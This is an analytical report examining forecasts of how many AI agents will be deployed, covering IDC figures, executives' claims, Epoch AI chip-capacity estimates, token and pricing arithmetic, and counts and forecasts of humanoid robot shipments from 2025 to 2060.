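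The implied price is wrong too. IDC expects the tokens to cost more than $68 billion a year to deliver, or about $50 per million. IT-Online reports that IDC expects sales of 40,000 trillion tokens in China in 2026 to bring in about 18.6 billion yuan, which is roughly 6.5 US cents per million. Chinese prices are low by world standards, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 700 times, especially as IDC expects the cost of each action to fall by 87%.

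A thousandfold error would explain most of this. If agents used 3.7 quadrillion tokens a day in 2029, each action would take about 17,000 tokens at 5 cents per million, and both numbers look reasonable. The slide's unit, "TeraTokens/Calls", suggests how the error might have happened. A call is a single request to a model or another program, and one call can easily involve a thousand tokens, so a total that mixes the two has no clear meaning. This is a guess, and even if it's right, token use would still have to grow 113-fold in one year to reach IDC's figure for 2030.

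The 2025 figure of 500 billion tokens has the same problem. It equals about 16 minutes of Google's current traffic from outside customers and works out to 11 tokens per task. Such a small starting figure produces very high growth rates. The Chinese article gives 3,418% a year, although its first and last figures imply about 4,900%. The September report gives 4,822.6% for 2026 to 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施*. That rate matches the earlier article's figures only if the growth takes five years from 2025, one year more than the report states.

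The 2030 total may be the most believable of the three. To reach it from the actual world volume in 2026, about 360 quadrillion tokens a year, use would have to grow about 4.5-fold each year. That is fast, but far slower than the 49-fold yearly growth in the September report.

This weakens the case for trusting the forecast of a billion agents, though it doesn't disprove it. The same model produces both the agent count and the token count, and outsiders can check only the token count, because nobody discloses agent numbers in a way that would allow the same test.

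The cost figures give some idea of how busy the average agent would be. Spread over a billion agents, $68 billion is $68 each per year, or 19 cents a day. IDC's Chinese branch says elsewhere that a single engineer who uses AI heavily can run up more than $100,000 a year in model costs, about as much as 1,500 of the agents in the forecast. A billion agents at $68 each could include many that sort emails or update a record, but few that do anything like a person's job.

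### What executives are counting

On an earnings call on 29 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that billions of people would have their own AI agent by about 2031, one that "understands your goals" and would help with money, health, relationships and the home (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). He is counting people who have an agent, so the total can't exceed the number of people online. IDC's forecast is for businesses, so it neither supports nor contradicts his claim.

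How bold the prediction is depends on what the assistant has to do. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in 2026, according to Rijo. If answering questions and remembering a few preferences were enough, a couple of large companies could reach "billions" within five years by upgrading apps people already have. But Zuckerberg describes an agent that handles a person's finances, which is more demanding, and the number of app users would be weak evidence of how many people trust an agent with that. Stanciuc points out that the prediction is also a business plan, because Meta hopes that consumer agents will earn enough to justify its spending on AI.

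Jensen Huang of Nvidia has spoken of 4 million agents working alongside the company's 40,000 employees, or 100 for each person. If IDC counted agents in the same way, Nvidia alone would account for about a twentieth of the 79.4 million agents it forecasts worldwide for 2026. In July 2025 Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, spoke of a billion agents inside his group alone. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce has also set a target of a billion. Son's figure is as many as IDC expects all the world's businesses to have in 2029, and 35 times IDC's world total for 2025. Son and IDC could both be right only if they define an agent very differently.

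In July 2026, Huang said that people should treat agents as tools and not as humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). On that view, 100 agents per employee describes how people use software, a bit like saying that an accountant has 100 spreadsheets. Comparing agents with employees makes the numbers sound like a workforce, but they don't mean that the company does the work of 4 million people.

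The largest number in circulation may be the one in MIT Media Lab's *What can we learn from a billion agents?*, a research summary that mentions a projection of more than 60 billion agents within a decade without attributing it to anyone. Sixty billion is 27 times IDC's total for 2030 and more than seven agents for every person alive. That would be impossible if the agents were personal assistants in Zuckerberg's sense, but easy to reach if every short-lived process counted as an agent.

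### One company, four counts

The following table uses Nvidia to show how much the choice of unit affects a count of agents. It assumes that all 40,000 Nvidia employees use agents in their daily work. The number of employees is real, but the other assumptions are invented.

| What counts as one agent | Assumption | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A configured agent, with its own name, instructions and permissions | 400 teams set up five each | 2,000 |
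| An employee's assistant | Everyone has one | 40,000 |
| A running session | Everyone has five tasks under way at the busiest moment | 200,000 |
| A sub-agent, which a main agent starts for one part of a task and then shuts down | Everyone assigns ten tasks a day, and each task uses ten sub-agents | 4 million a day |

The same company has 2,000 agents or 4 million on the same day, depending on what is counted. The highest count matches Huang's number, although he may have meant something else. Unlike the other three, it is the number of agents started during a day, because sub-agents last for minutes, much as shipments are the number of robots delivered during a year. At 4 million a day, Nvidia alone would start almost 1.5 billion sub-agents in a year, more than IDC forecasts for the entire world in 2029.

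Better technology also affects the counts in different ways. If a new model can do in one session what used to take ten sub-agents, the number of sub-agents falls sharply while the company gets just as much work done. If the company merges 20 narrow agents into one general agent, the number of configured agents falls. A falling count could therefore be a sign of progress, which makes agent counts hard to use as a measure of adoption.

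Running sessions are the closest of the four to a physical quantity because each one uses computing capacity while it runs, so estimates based on chip supply count them. IDC's "active agent" seems closest to the configured agent in the first row, but it must also have done something that day.

### How many agents are at work now?

The best 2026 surveys measure how many companies use agents rather than how many agents there are. IDC's December 2025 article reported that 40% of American enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had moved agents beyond trials and into production. Perilli's slides draw on two further IDC surveys of about 1,000 organisations each, from November 2025 and March 2026. In both, at most half of the organisations said they used agents in production across multiple business areas.

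Use is also uneven within companies. Another survey on the same slides found that 60% of 992 organisations were investing in agents for their IT departments, but only 13% for their legal departments. IDC described most enterprise adoption as "early and uneven" in the same April press release that forecast billions of agents.

A harder test is whether companies have reorganised their work around AI. *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (Gibson, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that 13% of enterprises worldwide, and 9% in Asia and the Pacific, ran most of their business processes "AI-first" in 2026. IDC expects these shares to reach 60% and 50% by 2029. Yang's estimate that agents carry out about 1% of the work exposed to AI also suggests that, although many companies have some agents, few depend on them for much.

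Product figures give another partial view. Meta said in July that the agents it runs for companies on its messaging apps had more than a million business users. That is a count of users, not agents, and a shop that tried the feature once may count as much as an airline that uses it to answer every customer.

These figures can't confirm or refute IDC's 79.4 million agents for 2026, but they show that most of the growth it forecasts by 2030 would have to come from companies using more agents each. IDC forecasts 28 times as many agents in 2030 as in 2026. If 40% of companies have agents today, universal adoption would multiply the number of companies using them by only 2.5, so the average company would need about 11 times as many agents as now. Starting from China's 27%, it would need about eight times as many.

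An elevenfold rise per company in four years is much more plausible for agents that employees build themselves in no-code tools, the type IDC expects to become most common, than for anything that needs a budget and a project team. Spreadsheets and shared folders multiplied in a similar way because nobody had to ask permission to make one. The forecast of a billion agents could well come true this way, but it would then be weaker evidence of economic change than it sounds, since most of the new agents might do very little.

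### When a count is useful

A company has security reasons to count its own agents. An agent that can read the customer database or approve a refund needs a login and permissions, as an employee does. If the person who set it up leaves, the agent may keep its access with nobody monitoring it. An attacker who takes control of an agent also gets its access. Security staff therefore need a list of every agent, what it can access and who is responsible for it.

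Microsoft sells Agent 365 for this purpose. Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Unveils New Tool To Help Companies Manage The Coming Surge* (2025) reports that customers want to measure their returns from agents and stop rogue programs from disrupting work. Archana Venkatraman of IDC reviewed the product and says its main strength is making agents' activity "visible, traceable, and manageable". IDC's Chinese branch expects the growth of agents to push half of chief information officers to automate identity checks and access permissions by 2029.

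For this purpose, each separate set of credentials should count as one agent. A sub-agent that borrows its parent's access for two minutes needs a record in the activity log, but it doesn't need its own entry on the list unless it receives its own login. An auditor can check the count by comparing the list with the accounts on the company's systems.

Other purposes call for other units. A team that buys computing capacity needs to know how many sessions run at the busiest time of day, while a finance department needs the number of tokens or completed tasks, since suppliers increasingly charge for those. A company with 2,000 configured agents could therefore face a far larger bill than one with 50,000.

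Inventories of this kind could also improve the forecasts. If Microsoft and its competitors published how many agents their customers had registered, and how many of those completed a task on an average day, IDC's 79.4 million could be compared with those counts. The counts would miss unregistered agents and cover only customers of the participating companies, but the current forecasts have no count of existing agents.

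## How many agents could the world's AI chips run?

With no count of working agents to go on, some researchers instead estimate how many the world's AI chips could run at once, by multiplying three numbers:

agents = chips × share of chips running agents × agents per chip

The result is the number of agent sessions running at the same time. Agents that are set up but waiting for work use little or no chip capacity and aren't included, so these estimates can't be compared directly with IDC's count of deployed agents.

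### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

In their October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, Li and Bye calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be built with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip could run.

If the world's AI chips ran today's most capable models, such as those behind the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, the agents could run day and night and would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs much less hardware. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

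A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent running nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 full-time workers. Dividing 140 million and 700 million workers by 4.2 gives about 33 million and 167 million agents. The phrase "hundreds of millions of AI agents" in Epoch's headline fits the number of workers better than the number of frontier-model agents.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 can run 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once in a benchmark. Dividing 1.9 billion agents by 57.5 gives 33 million chips. With that many chips, the range for frontier models works out to one to five agents per chip.

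| | Frontier models, low | Frontier models, high | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Agents running at once | 33 million | 167 million | 1.9 billion |
| Equivalent in 40-hour weeks | 140 million | 700 million | 8 billion |

An older forecast suggests that 33 million chips is about right. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected chipmakers to produce the equivalent of 96 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, from 2025 to 2027. He put the raw speed of the B200, a close relative of the GB300, at 2.5 times that of the H100, so his forecast is equivalent to about 38 million B200s. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Dean also treated memory as one of the main limits on production.

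Both figures are for chips made, which must be installed and powered before they can run agents. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay when all this hardware comes into use.

### Why hours are not output

Even the low estimate of 140 million full-time equivalents exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. But this comparison measures only hours worked, so an agent that spends a night failing to fix a bug counts as much as one that fixes it in the same time.

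An earlier estimate tried to measure the work itself. In 2025 Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its models could already do. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 model was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided by the number of tokens that a person would get through in a working day. It had two ways of finding that second number:

- **Thinking speed.** People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing by this gives 80 million workers.
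- **Tokens per task.** On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which makes 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million agents, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method, which divides the chips' computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gave only about 100,000.

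The same conversions apply to the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents. Suppose each produces 20 tokens a second without pause, or about 12 million a week. They would equal 19 billion full-time workers based on thinking speed, or between 570 million and 5.7 billion based on tokens per task. The hours-based figure of 8 billion falls inside the very wide span from 570 million to 19 billion, but it is no more authoritative than the others. The tokens-per-task range is probably the most informative because it starts from completed work, although it comes from a different model and only from software tasks.

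Agents produce tokens intermittently. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that a session alternates between sending requests to the model, running tools and waiting. An agent that starts a 20-minute software test produces no tokens until the test finishes. The chip can serve other agents in the meantime, so the number of open sessions could be higher than the estimate, though each would do less work.

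The quality of the agents' work also matters. In a November 2026 test listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the institute's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its capabilities index. A model below that standard can still be very useful, but someone has to check its work, and the calculation doesn't include the checker's hours.

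Some work also can't be split among more workers. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra agents mostly have to wait. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, this could slow AI research even with millions of automated researchers.

### What decides the number of agents per chip

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last term of the formula, agents per chip. To write the next token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, from its memory. It can do this once for all the agents it is serving together. It also has to read each agent's stored context, a record of the text that the agent has processed so far, known as the KV cache. As a simplified formula:

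n = (B/s − W) / (kL)

Here n is the number of agents, B is how much data the system can read from memory each second, and s is the number of tokens each agent should get per second. W is the size of the model, k is the memory each token of context takes up, and L is the context length in tokens.

The following table starts with a rack of chips that reads 500 terabytes a second from memory and runs a 1-terabyte model. Each agent has a context of 100,000 tokens, which takes up 5 gigabytes. These inputs are invented, and the rack is assumed to have enough memory for the model and every agent's context.

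| Change | Agents on the rack |
|---|---|
| None, with 60 tokens a second for each agent | 1,467 |
| Only 20 tokens a second | 4,800 |
| 180 tokens a second | 356 |
| Context ten times as long | 147 |
| Model five times as large | 667 |
| Memory twice as fast | 3,133 |

Tripling the speed from 60 to 180 tokens a second cuts the number of agents to about a quarter, because the rack must read the whole model more often and has less capacity left for contexts. Making the model five times as large only roughly halves the number, but the true effect would be bigger because real large models usually also need more memory for each token of context. The formula leaves out the work of reading new text and several techniques that let a chip produce more than one token each time it reads the weights.

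Agents need long contexts because each file they open and each test result they receive is added to the context. The benchmark behind the figure of 57.5 agents per chip replays the work of real coding agents on public software projects. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns, with inputs that average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000.

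Other agents work with much longer records. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis with coding sessions of up to 1 million tokens. Older tests typically sent a single request of 8,000 tokens and asked for 1,000 back. In AgentX's sessions, the system has already processed and stored more than 95% of the input, so the chip doesn't have to process that text again, but it does have to keep it in memory or fetch it from somewhere slower.

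The same pattern appears in ordinary use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Most of the agents' tokens were context they were rereading, so total token counts greatly overstate how much new text agents write.

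A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model similar to Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, depending on the length of the requests. If agents take on longer jobs and their average context grows to five times that of the benchmark, the formula suggests that the number of DeepSeek agents would fall from 1.9 billion to roughly 400 million.

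**Serving speed.** Artificial Analysis measures capacity by adding agents until the system can no longer run each one at a target speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it uses three target speeds (20, 60 and 180 tokens a second), each with a limit on how long an agent waits for its first token. A forecaster can therefore forecast more agents by assuming that each one runs more slowly. At 20 tokens a second, an agent that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 would take between 1.4 and 14 hours to do software work that takes a human an hour.

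Nvidia's older H200 runs only 1.4 of these agents at once, according to Wccftech, while the GB300 runs about 41 times as many. Per megawatt, the GB300's advantage shrinks to about 24 times, or 61,400 agents against 2,600. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. The power figures also leave out cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

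Software settings alone can change the result. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens a second, about 50% more than Wccftech's figure. Artificial Analysis says configurations for the model have improved almost daily since its release, so an estimate based on one month's benchmark can quickly become too low.

Because chip generations differ so much, an estimate based on memory shipments alone would be too high for chips built early in the period. The H200 has about half as much high-bandwidth memory as the GB300, so it would count as half a GB300, even though it runs far fewer than half as many agents. The estimate would be too low for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which can do more with the same amount of memory.

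Growth in capacity is also easy to underestimate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power, grew only 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). If those rates held for two years, capacity would grow 21-fold by the index and 7-fold by the arithmetic measure.

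Extrapolating the higher rate would be risky, though, because much of the gain probably came from a one-time change, the replacement of older chips with the generation that includes the GB300. The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown more steadily, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How many of the chips would run agents?

Li and Bye's headline figures assume that all 33 million chips run agents, but AI companies need many of them to train new models and run experiments. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models. If the same share applied worldwide, the range for frontier models would fall from 33–167 million agents to 15–73 million.

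Even that share includes chatbots and other uses that don't involve agents. Google and Meta also use many AI chips to choose which videos, posts and ads people see. Dean estimated that, at the end of 2024, only about 30% of those two companies' AI chips were used to develop general-purpose AI.

AI companies may also prefer to use their chips for research. In Dean's scenario for late 2027, the leading company uses about 35% of its computing power for experiments and 20% for generating training data. Only about 6% goes to running the AI researchers that plan the experiments. A company that thought its agents were valuable might rent out fewer of them so that it could use the capacity to develop better ones.

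### Earlier counts and the choice of chips

The first estimates were based on the chips used to train a single model. In 2022 the AI researcher and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He reasoned that training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy.

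Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy applied the same idea to GPT-4 in 2023. He estimated that OpenAI's training run had used about 3 × 10^18 operations a second, and that producing a token took about 10^12 operations. On those figures, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten tokens a second each. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected that by the time AI reached human level, much larger fleets of chips would be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

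The training-run method may count the wrong chips. If a company's largest training run uses a tenth of its chips, the company could run ten times as many copies as the method suggests. It might also rent chips from others, though rivals need chips too and may have none to spare. In another analysis, Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A count of one company's chips helps in judging how large an AI workforce that company could direct. The world total is more relevant to the effect on jobs, because it makes little difference to workers which company owns the chips.

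Much of the growth in these estimates comes from which chips they count. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers in 2025 came from about 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using to run models. Li and Bye's 33 million GB300s equal roughly 83 million H100s by Dean's conversion, about 170 times as many. Scaling the 2025 result in proportion would give about 1.2 billion workers, above the top of Li and Bye's range for frontier models. So the rise from 7 million to hundreds of millions doesn't mean that Epoch now thinks each chip can do more work.

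Dean's forecast gives far fewer agents than Li and Bye's but perhaps the most labour per chip. He expected the leading company to have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and to use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. At that speed, 1 million copies do as much thinking as 50 million people working without a break, or 210 million people on a 40-hour week. The copies would need the equivalent of only about 1 million H100s, because Dean assumed large software improvements and specially designed chips.

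Dean's forecast of the number of chips, the part that can already be checked, was fairly close. He projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported that Epoch counted more than 15 million in January 2026. This supports his method for counting chips, but not his estimates of how many agents would run on them or how fast.

### Would anyone pay for them?

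Li and Bye also estimated the agents' revenue, assuming that 20% of the computing power would run models for paying customers at the prices AI companies now charge software developers. Their main estimate, for frontier models, is $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue at the leading AI developers has recently been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

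Even that trend is faster than any company of their size has achieved, and selling all the chips' capacity without a price cut would require customers to spend roughly three to five times more than the trend implies. If spending stays on trend, either many chips will go unused or prices will have to fall. A price cut of 62–81% would let the companies sell all the capacity for $1 trillion.

Prices have room to fall. About 6.6 million chips, 20 per cent of the 33 million, would serve customers, so each would have to bring in $390,000 to $800,000 of revenue a year. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. That excludes buildings, power and the chips used for research, but even spread over all 33 million chips, the revenue would be $80,000–$160,000 per chip every year. Such margins are possible while customers are competing for scarce capacity, but they would be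 hard to sustain if supply grew as fast as Li and Bye project and several companies offered similar models.

Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye, objected to their use of current prices for a similar reason. He said, without giving a source, that prices had been halving every quarter. If that continued for five quarters, to the end of 2027, prices would fall by 97% and the same capacity would earn only about $80 billion to $165 billion. But prices fall partly because each chip can serve more users, so if agents became much cheaper, the world's chips could probably also run more of them. McMullen himself thought lower prices would shift more knowledge work to AI.

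Some evidence also suggests that demand could keep up with capacity. Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run models is a little more than tripling. But it puts demand anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and capacity at the end of 2025 anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion. Demand could therefore have been eight times capacity already, or only a hundredth of it, in which case it would take about four years to catch up at these growth rates. The upper estimates of demand also assume that every software engineer in the world uses AI the way engineers at the largest technology companies do, though most have smaller budgets.

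Li and Bye reach no conclusion about whether there will be a glut. Their estimate is good evidence that by about 2028 there could be enough chips to run tens of millions of frontier-model agents at once, or several hundred million cheaper ones. It is very little evidence of how many will actually run, because that depends on how much useful work people can hand over to them and what it costs to check the results. It is also compatible with IDC's forecast of 2.2 billion deployed agents in 2030, because most of those could be idle at any given moment, and together they might need only a small fraction of these chips.

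## How many humanoid robots exist, and could there be a billion?

Robots should be easier to count than software agents, because each one is shipped from a factory to a customer. According to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, makers had delivered between 55,000 and 60,000 humanoids worldwide by the end of September 2026, about two-thirds of them since January. That total includes robots that have since broken or are in storage, so fewer are in use. Other organisations' counts range from roughly half to roughly double Counterpoint's.

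### The disputed count

Estimates of humanoid robots sold, shipped or installed in 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). The market research firm Omdia put shipments at about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2025), and IDC put shipments at about 18,000 (Jiemian, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*).

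The firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, as did the Taiwanese publisher DIGITIMES, according to Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

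Two Chinese industry bodies give much higher counts. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted more than 30,000 robots from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a count of more than 40,000 by a group called the Committee of 100, and a Chinese share of 97% of the world total, which implies about 41,000 worldwide.

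| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 | |
| Omdia | 13,000 | |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | | 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 (Chinese makers only) | | 40,000 |

Height explains much of the IFR's low figure. The federation's announcement, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size robots, taller than 140 centimetres. That excludes Unitree's main seller, the G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. The IFR also omits consumer and military robots, and it doesn't extrapolate from its sample of suppliers to the whole industry. However, its definition is broad enough to allow robots on wheels.

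Market research firms disagree less about shipments from the two largest makers, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree, than about shipments from all the others. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counts about 16,700 robots from the pair and Smart Analytics Global counts 14,300. IDC counts about 13,600, based on the figures in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. IDC still has the highest total of the three because it counts about 11,400 robots from other makers, compared with 5,300 for Counterpoint and 4,800 for Smart Analytics Global.

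A count could miss many small makers. China had more than 140 robot makers in 2025, with over 330 humanoid models between them, according to a government report cited in Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). IDC also mentions small, cheap humanoids sold online for teaching children and keeping people company. A firm that excludes these as toys will have a lower total. The two Chinese bodies may include even more such machines, but neither total comes with a definition, and the two totals differ by 10,000.

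Counts also differ because some companies build robots for their own use. Counterpoint ranked Tesla among the top five for installations in 2025, while Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia put Tesla's shipments at a few hundred at most. Tesla uses its robots in its own factories, so they can count as installed without being sold.

All the counts show shipments growing very fast, but the headline rates overstate the current pace. IDC's 432% is the increase from the first half of 2025, when makers shipped only about 4,700 robots, to the first half of 2026. Makers shipped some 13,300 in the second half of 2025, so the most recent six-month rise was about 88%. If that pace continued, shipments would grow about 250% a year, faster than any forecast for the rest of the decade. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than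 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

### What buyers do with the robots

By IDC's count, 69% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres. At these centres, people guide robots through tasks to record examples that later robots can learn from. Counterpoint's breakdown is similar, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research and data collection, about 19% to service work such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

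By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, or about 300,000 every six months.

Smart Analytics Global reaches the opposite conclusion, that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses. The two firms may disagree because they define "commercial" differently. Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. These rentals are a commercial use, but Counterpoint would count them as entertainment.

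The IFR's own descriptions are also hard to reconcile. Its announcement says the 7,000 full-size robots were for uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies collecting training data had bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Both could be true if the announcement describes what makers designed the robots to do and Bieller was describing how customers used them.

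These uses matter for the long-range forecasts because research and stage performances will never require a billion robots. Customers who buy robots for data collection do so to make future robots more useful. This demand resembles research spending, and it will shrink if the better robots don't arrive. Much of the money also comes from the Chinese state, which has told local governments to subsidise robot startups with land and office space and ordered banks to lend to them on favourable terms.

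There is some evidence that demand is broadening. Research, education, performances and data collection accounted for 83.8% of IDC's total in 2025, leaving about 2,900 robots for all other uses. In the first half of 2026, other uses accounted for 31% of the total, or more than 7,500 robots, which is about five times as many per month as in 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 twice, from 14,000 to 50,000. The forecast counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes, trials before an order or robots that makers keep for themselves. In June the bank also raised its forecast for 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000 (Chen, 2026, *China's robot rush*). Bank of America expects 90,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

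| Forecast | Area | 2026 | 2030 | Implied growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, before June | China | 28,000 | 262,000 | 75% |
| Morgan Stanley, from June | China | 50,000 | 446,000 | 73% |
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 60,000 | 500,000 | 70% |
| Bank of America | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 91% |

*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Bank of America's growth rate as 86%, which would fit a starting figure of about 100,000 rather than 90,000.

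Morgan Stanley's June revision raised the 2026 forecast by 79% and the 2030 forecast by 70%, so it starts from a higher base but implies nearly the same growth rate as before. The extra sales in 2026 support the higher base, but they don't show that sales will keep growing by 73% a year for another four years. Most of the 446,000 forecast for 2030 depends on that assumption.

By Counterpoint's count, humanoid robot shipments for 2026 will total about 54,000 if makers ship as many in the fourth quarter as in the third. Counterpoint's own forecast of more than 50,000 would then be right, and Smart Analytics Global's would be slightly high. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require about 52,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. The Committee of 100's count, however, passed 40,000 in June, which makes 90,000 look easy to reach.

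Morgan Stanley's 50,000 is harder to check, because "China's shipments" could mean robots that Chinese companies make or robots that Chinese customers buy. IDC put the Chinese companies' share at 95% and the Chinese customers' share at 78% for the first half of the year. Applied to 54,000, those shares give about 51,000 and 42,000 robots, so the bank's figure would be nearly right on the first reading and about 8,000 too high on the second.

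Other forecasters have raised their forecasts too. In April, IDC (2026) expected more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, and by September it expected more than 750,000. It cited growing production capacity, a wider range of uses and the first sales to consumers. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, about as many as Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026. Omdia now expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

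So far the forecasts have mostly been too low, and shipments of several hundred thousand robots in 2030 would not be surprising. The main risk to these forecasts is a pause in demand, since laboratories and rental companies may soon have enough robots and factories may not want them yet. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley itself warned of excessive competition and long-run excess capacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

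Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030. That works out to $40,000 a robot in 2026 and about $34,000 in 2030, a fall of only 16%. The fall is so small partly because the bank expects full-size humanoids, which cost more, to rise from 30% of the market in 2026 to 70% in 2028. But IDC already puts the average price worldwide just below $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. If prices keep falling at that rate, the bank could be right about the number of robots and still overestimate the revenue.

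### The long-range forecasts

Forecasts for 2035 and later differ enormously, partly because some count annual shipments and others count robots in use.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | 1.4 million shipped a year |
| Omdia | 2035 | 2.6 million shipped a year |
| Morgan Stanley | 2035 | 13 million in use |
| Berg Insight | 2040 | 26 million shipped a year |
| Elon Musk | 2040 | at least 10 billion in use |
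| Morgan Stanley | 2050 | 1 billion in use |
| Bank of America | 2060 | 3 billion in use |

In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast that the 2035 market would be worth $38 billion, or about 1.4 million robots at about $27,000 each. This may prove too low, because several forecasters now expect the industry to approach 1.4 million robots a year by the early 2030s. Omdia forecasts nearly 2.6 million, assuming that robots become more capable and cheaper (Gizmochina, 2026). That implies growth of about 70% a year from 2025.

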